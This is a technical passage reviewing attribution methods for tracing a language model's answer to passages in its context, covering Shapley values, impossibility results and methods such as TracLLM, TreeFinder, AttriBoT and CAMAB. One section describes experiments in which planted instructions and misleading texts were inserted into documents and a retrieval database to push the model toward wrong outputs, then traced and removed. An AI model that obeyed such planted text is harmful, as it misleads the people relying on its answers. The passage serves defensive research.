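But symmetry and completeness also prevent Shapley values from distinguishing the two cases. The total is 1 in both, and the two passages are interchangeable, so each must get 1/2.

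The conditions also don't specify the baseline. Chen and colleagues give an example with two equivalent models that use a person's height, weight and gender, and make the same prediction for a given man. With a baseline of all zeros, his gender gets a score of 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1.

### A necessary passage that scores zero

The dummy condition holds in only one direction, because a feature with a Shapley value of zero may still matter. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that, for any number of features, some pass/fail functions have Shapley values that are misleading about which features are relevant to a prediction.

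A variation on the earlier parity example shows how this can happen. Passages 12 and 47 each still report that a clerk swapped the Braga and Porto entries, but passage 30 now says that one of those swaps never happened. With the full prompt, the model answers "Porto", because only one swap remains. Without passage 30, the two swaps cancel and the model answers "Braga".

Passage 30 is therefore necessary. But if the prompt contains only one of the two reports, adding passage 30 cancels the only swap and spoils the answer. Its Shapley value is

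1/3 × 1 − 1/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 1 = 0,

where the first term is for joining both reports and the other two are for joining one. Passages 12 and 47 get 1/2 each, exactly as they would if passage 30 did nothing. Leave-one-out gives all three passages a score of 1.

### What complete and linear scores cannot establish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a broader result for features that vary continuously, such as an applicant's income or a pixel's brightness. They ask whether a person can tell from a feature's score alone how a small change in that feature would affect the output. Their theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature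 gets the score its own function would give it.

Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. SHAP uses Shapley values. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of the model's output along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

The theorems need two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range under study. Second, the possible models include simple piecewise linear functions, as the class of ordinary neural networks does.

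A model that depends only on income illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose the applicant's income is 50, the baseline income is 0, and the score for income is 0.3. From linearity and completeness, we can infer that f(50) − f(0) = 0.3, but nothing else about f. Near 50, the output may rise, fall or stay flat, because changes elsewhere between 0 and 50 can keep the total difference at 0.3. The same argument works for any score and any behaviour near the applicant's income.

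Someone who uses such scores to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling, therefore can't be sure of doing better than chance. In the terms of group testing, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where both are worst cases over all the models in question. Tossing a coin does equally well. A positive score doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that changing it would have no effect. They cite a study of cancer trials that drew the second of these conclusions about rules for who could take part.

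These are worst cases, and the scores might work better on trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They used the scores to infer which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

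The theorems don't directly cover masking, where a feature has only two states, but passages 12 and 47 show a similar problem. Their Shapley values are the same in both truth tables, but removing passage 12 changes the answer in only one of them.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changes of interest. For a single feature, they describe a test that tries n random changes and reports an effect if any of them moves the output enough. It never reports an effect for a feature that has none, and it detects a real one with probability

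1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where ε is the size of the effect, δ is the largest change tried and L is a limit on how steep the model can be. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time. For ten features at once, they estimate about 20,000 queries, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Subset search also tests changes directly, but reduces the number of queries by assuming that few features matter.

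### Replies and limits

One defence of attribution scores is that the theorems test them on a task they were not designed for. Chen and colleagues, who include the two inventors of SHAP, present Shapley values as a way to share credit, and a fair division of profit doesn't have to predict what happens when one employee leaves. This is a good defence of the Shapley value as a definition, but it also means that a value near zero doesn't show that removing the feature would change nothing.

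*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds by scoring groups of features instead of single features. It argues that the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues rely on complex functions and suggest no clear way forward. Its own negative result is stronger in one respect, since it shows that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. But the paper also proves a positive result for group scores. SPEX applies the same principle when it gives a pair of passages its own term.

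*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which it describes as complementary. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete across different trained models. The paper proposes combining scores from several models. The limit matters less for the bridge question, which concerns one answer from one model.

Bilodeau and colleagues accept that gradients correctly describe small enough changes and that all the usual methods are right about linear models. Scores are also reliable for masks when the value function is additive, because leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and exact regression weights then all equal wᵢ. The earlier check for additivity therefore also helps show whether the choice of score matters.

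### Where scores do better than sets

Attribution scores are useful when many features have small effects. Suppose 64 customer comments each raise a model's sales forecast by the same small amount, and a subset passes if it keeps at least 90% of the total increase. Any 58 comments then form a minimal sufficient set, so the set a search returns depends only on the order of the comments. Scores would show that all 64 contribute equally. If some comments mattered more than others, scores could rank them, while a set would only show which comments it includes. Shapley values are also defined however many features matter, although estimating them may take many queries.

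Scores can also guide a search. If a ranking puts passages 12 and 47 at the top, an investigator can test that pair directly. A poor ranking would lengthen the search but wouldn't make the test results wrong.

### Narrowing groups by score

Several methods for tracing a language model's answer to its context combine scores with the group searches described earlier. Wang and colleagues' TracLLM splits the context into groups, scores them, keeps the K groups with the highest scores and splits each of those in half. It repeats this until K single passages remain. With its default of K = 5, it would start with eight groups of eight passages for the bridge question, then score ten groups in each of three more rounds.

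The scores are mainly estimates of Shapley values from 20 random orders. Estimating them takes about 700 queries for 64 passages, compared with about 1,260 for scoring every passage directly. For 12,800 words, it takes about 2,100 queries instead of 256,000.

TracLLM changes the Shapley value by averaging only the largest 20% of a group's effects. Passage 12 has an effect of 1 in half the orders whether the model needs both passages or only one, so it scores about 1 in either case. The scores no longer add up to the total effect, but they better show whether a passage matters at all. TracLLM also computes leave-one-out scores and scores from adding a group to an empty prompt, and uses the highest of the three.

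Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to test whether this could find text planted by an attacker. In one experiment, they inserted five copies of an instruction to give a wrong answer into each of 100 long documents from MuSiQue, a question-answering dataset. In another, based on the Natural Questions dataset, they planted five misleading texts per question in a database from which the model received 50 passages. Each method chose five passages. The table gives the share of chosen passages that were planted and the average time per answer.

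| Method | MuSiQue | Time | Natural Questions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one passage to an empty prompt | 0.94 | 4 s | 0.87 | 2 s |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 s | 0.24 | 33 s |
| Shapley values, 5 or 10 orders | 0.68 | 456 s | 0.82 | 152 s |
| ContextCite, 500 masks | 0.72 | 411 s | 0.83 | 180 s |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 s | 0.89 | 144 s |

Leave-one-out fails here because the planted texts are duplicates. Adding one passage at a time is nearly as accurate as TracLLM and takes about 1% as long. Shapley values from 20 orderings reach 0.95 on MuSiQue but take 1,876 seconds to compute.

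TracLLM's advantage is clearer when the planted passages work only together. In one test with GPT-4o-mini, one passage gave Bob's favourite phrase and another told the model to output it. Adding one passage at a time found 14% of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95%. The test didn't include leave-one-out, which should also do well when the model needs both passages.

Wang and colleagues also ran a form of the remove-only test. When each document contained three planted instructions, removing the five passages TracLLM chose reduced the attack's success rate on MuSiQue from 77% to 3%.

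### When narrowing loses a passage

Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM finds every responsible text when the output requires all the texts in some set, or when any one text in the set is enough. The readout must also be pass/fail, K must be at least the size of the set, and the Shapley values must be exact. A group then has a positive value if it contains a responsible text and zero otherwise, so every group with a responsible text stays in the top K. Unlike in ordinary halving, the investigator doesn't need to know in advance whether to remove groups or add them.

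The guarantee doesn't cover a mixture of the two patterns. Suppose passage 45 is enough by itself, and passages 12 and 47 are also enough together. In the first round, passages 45 and 47 are both in the group 41–48. When that group is present, the model answers "Porto" with or without passage 12. When it is absent, passage 12 has no effect because passage 47 is missing. The group with passage 12 therefore scores zero, the same as the six irrelevant groups, and TracLLM may discard it.

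*TreeFinder*, which Pirenne, Lambrechts and colleagues present in *Contributive Attribution for Question Answering via Tree-based Context Pruning*, builds the keep-only and remove-only tests into its score. For a chunk r of the context C and an answer A, the score is

α × [log p(A | C without r) − log p(A | ∅)] + (1 − α) × [log p(A | C) − log p(A | r)].

Lower scores are better. The first bracket is small if removing the chunk destroys the answer, and the second is small if the chunk alone preserves it. TreeFinder starts with about six chunks, keeps the best three and divides them further, down to single sentences.

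Suppose a failing prompt lowers the log-probability of "Porto" by 4, and α is 0.25, as in the main experiments. An irrelevant chunk scores 4. A chunk that contains only passage 12 scores 3 if the model needs both passages and 1 if either is enough, so TreeFinder can detect both patterns. If two chains of two passages each support the answer and all four passages are in different chunks, every chunk scores 4 and TreeFinder can't identify the relevant ones. Pirenne and colleagues give no guarantee that TreeFinder recovers the right sentences.

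They compared it with two other methods on HotpotQA, using Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct-1M.

| Method | Average queries | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 | 5.84 s |
| TreeFinder | 46.9 | 5.72 s |
| TracLLM | 293.3 | 25.6 s |

TreeFinder takes no longer than ContextCite because about half of its queries contain only a small part of the context. Its accuracy was mixed. On a version of the same score with equal weights, it did worse than the other methods for the top one to three sentences and better for larger sets. The median HotpotQA question in the test had only two supporting sentences, which is in the range where TreeFinder did worse. TracLLM did better on LongBench-v2 and on LooGLE questions that depend on nearby text. The comparison also favours TreeFinder somewhat, because the other methods don't optimise this score.

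### Faster leave-one-out scores

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, accept leave-one-out as the target and try to approximate it with less computation. Their method first removes whole paragraphs one at a time to find those with the largest effects. It then builds a prompt from only those paragraphs and removes single sentences from it. With 64 passages in eight groups, keeping two groups would take 26 queries instead of 65. This resembles Dorfman's two rounds, except that the second round uses a shortened prompt.

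The narrowing assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences. On HotpotQA, the two quantities had a correlation of 0.97. This is good evidence for that dataset, but the method may still discard a paragraph whose sentences have effects that cancel out.

AttriBoT also reduces the compute needed for each run. It reuses the computations for text before the removed part, which makes exact leave-one-out scoring about 1.6 times as fast. It can also compute the scores with a smaller model from the same family. On HotpotQA, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one, and the correlation for a 1-billion-parameter model was 0.88.

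Liu and colleagues tested combinations of these techniques on HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QASPER, a dataset of questions about scientific papers. The large models were Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. AttriBoT was up to 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out scoring, and for the same computing time it was better than ContextCite at finding the sources with the largest leave-one-out scores. That measure doesn't test whether leave-one-out finds the right sources, and AttriBoT fails on duplicates just as leave-one-out does. But a small model's scores could be used to order the sources for a prefix search on the large model, which would then check the result.

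### Choosing masks with a bandit method

In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2026) keep every sentence separate and use fewer queries by choosing the masks adaptively. In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and has to balance trying uncertain options against using those that already look good.

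CAMAB assumes that the log-probability of the answer is a sum of one weight per sentence plus noise. It keeps a probability distribution over the weights, draws one set of weights at random from it, and runs the model on the sentences whose drawn weights are positive. It then updates the distribution and repeats. Sentences that have helped so far are included more often, but the random draws still sometimes include sentences whose weights are uncertain.

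The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and 10,000 examples each from HotpotQA, TyDi QA and the CNN/DailyMail news articles. The table shows how far the answer's log-probability fell after removing the highest-scoring sentence, with 40 queries for each method.

| Dataset | CAMAB | SHAP | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.429 |
| TyDi QA | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.429 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.358 |

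CAMAB's gain over SHAP is clear only on HotpotQA. On 200 of its questions, CAMAB's top sentence was one human annotators had marked as necessary 78% of the time, compared with 68% for SHAP. The comparison with ContextCite is less direct because the two methods use different readouts.

CAMAB doesn't discard groups, so it can't lose a passage the way TracLLM can. But its additive formula can still be wrong. Pan and colleagues argue that the method captures interactions implicitly through its *precision matrix*, which records how often each pair of sentences appeared together. However, the matrix update uses only the masks, so the readouts affect the matrix only by influencing which masks come next. Pan and colleagues also warn that the method may settle on a poor solution if it explores too little, and they give no guarantee that it finds the right sentences.

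### Choosing a method

The table lists the main options for 64 passages. Where the number of queries depends on how many passages matter, the table gives the number assumed to matter. "Either" in the readout column means the method works with pass/fail results or numbers.

| Question | Method | Queries | Readout | Interactions it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would removing this one passage change the output? | Leave-one-out | 65 for all passages | Either | Any, but tests only the full prompt |
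| Which passages matter, if the model needs all of them? | Halving, by removing pools | 15 for two | Pass/fail | One conjunction |
| Which passages matter, if any one is enough? | Halving, by adding pools | About 15 for two | Pass/fail | Duplicates |
| Which passages matter, if one of those two patterns holds but it isn't clear which? | TracLLM | About 700 | Either; the guarantee needs pass/fail | One conjunction or one set of duplicates |
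| Which few passages are enough? | Prefix search, keeping prefixes | 14 for two | Pass/fail | Any monotone pattern |
| Which passages must go to stop the output? | Prefix search, removing prefixes | About 14 for two | Pass/fail | Any monotone pattern |
| Which passages have the largest average effects? | LASSO on random masks, or CAMAB | 32 or more | Numeric | Weak ones |
| How should the passages share the credit? | Shapley values, 100 orders | 6,302, or about 600 if monotone and pass/fail | Either | Any, but can't tell a chain from duplicates |
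| Which passages act together? | ProxySPEX | 768 to 3,072 | Numeric | Sparse, with smaller groups inside larger ones |
| Which passages matter, if the pattern is unknown? | Halving the path between masks | 136 for three | Pass/fail | Any, if few passages matter |
| Does a chosen set hold up when other passages change? | New random masks that keep the set | 300 for a 1% limit | Pass/fail | Any, for masks drawn the same way |
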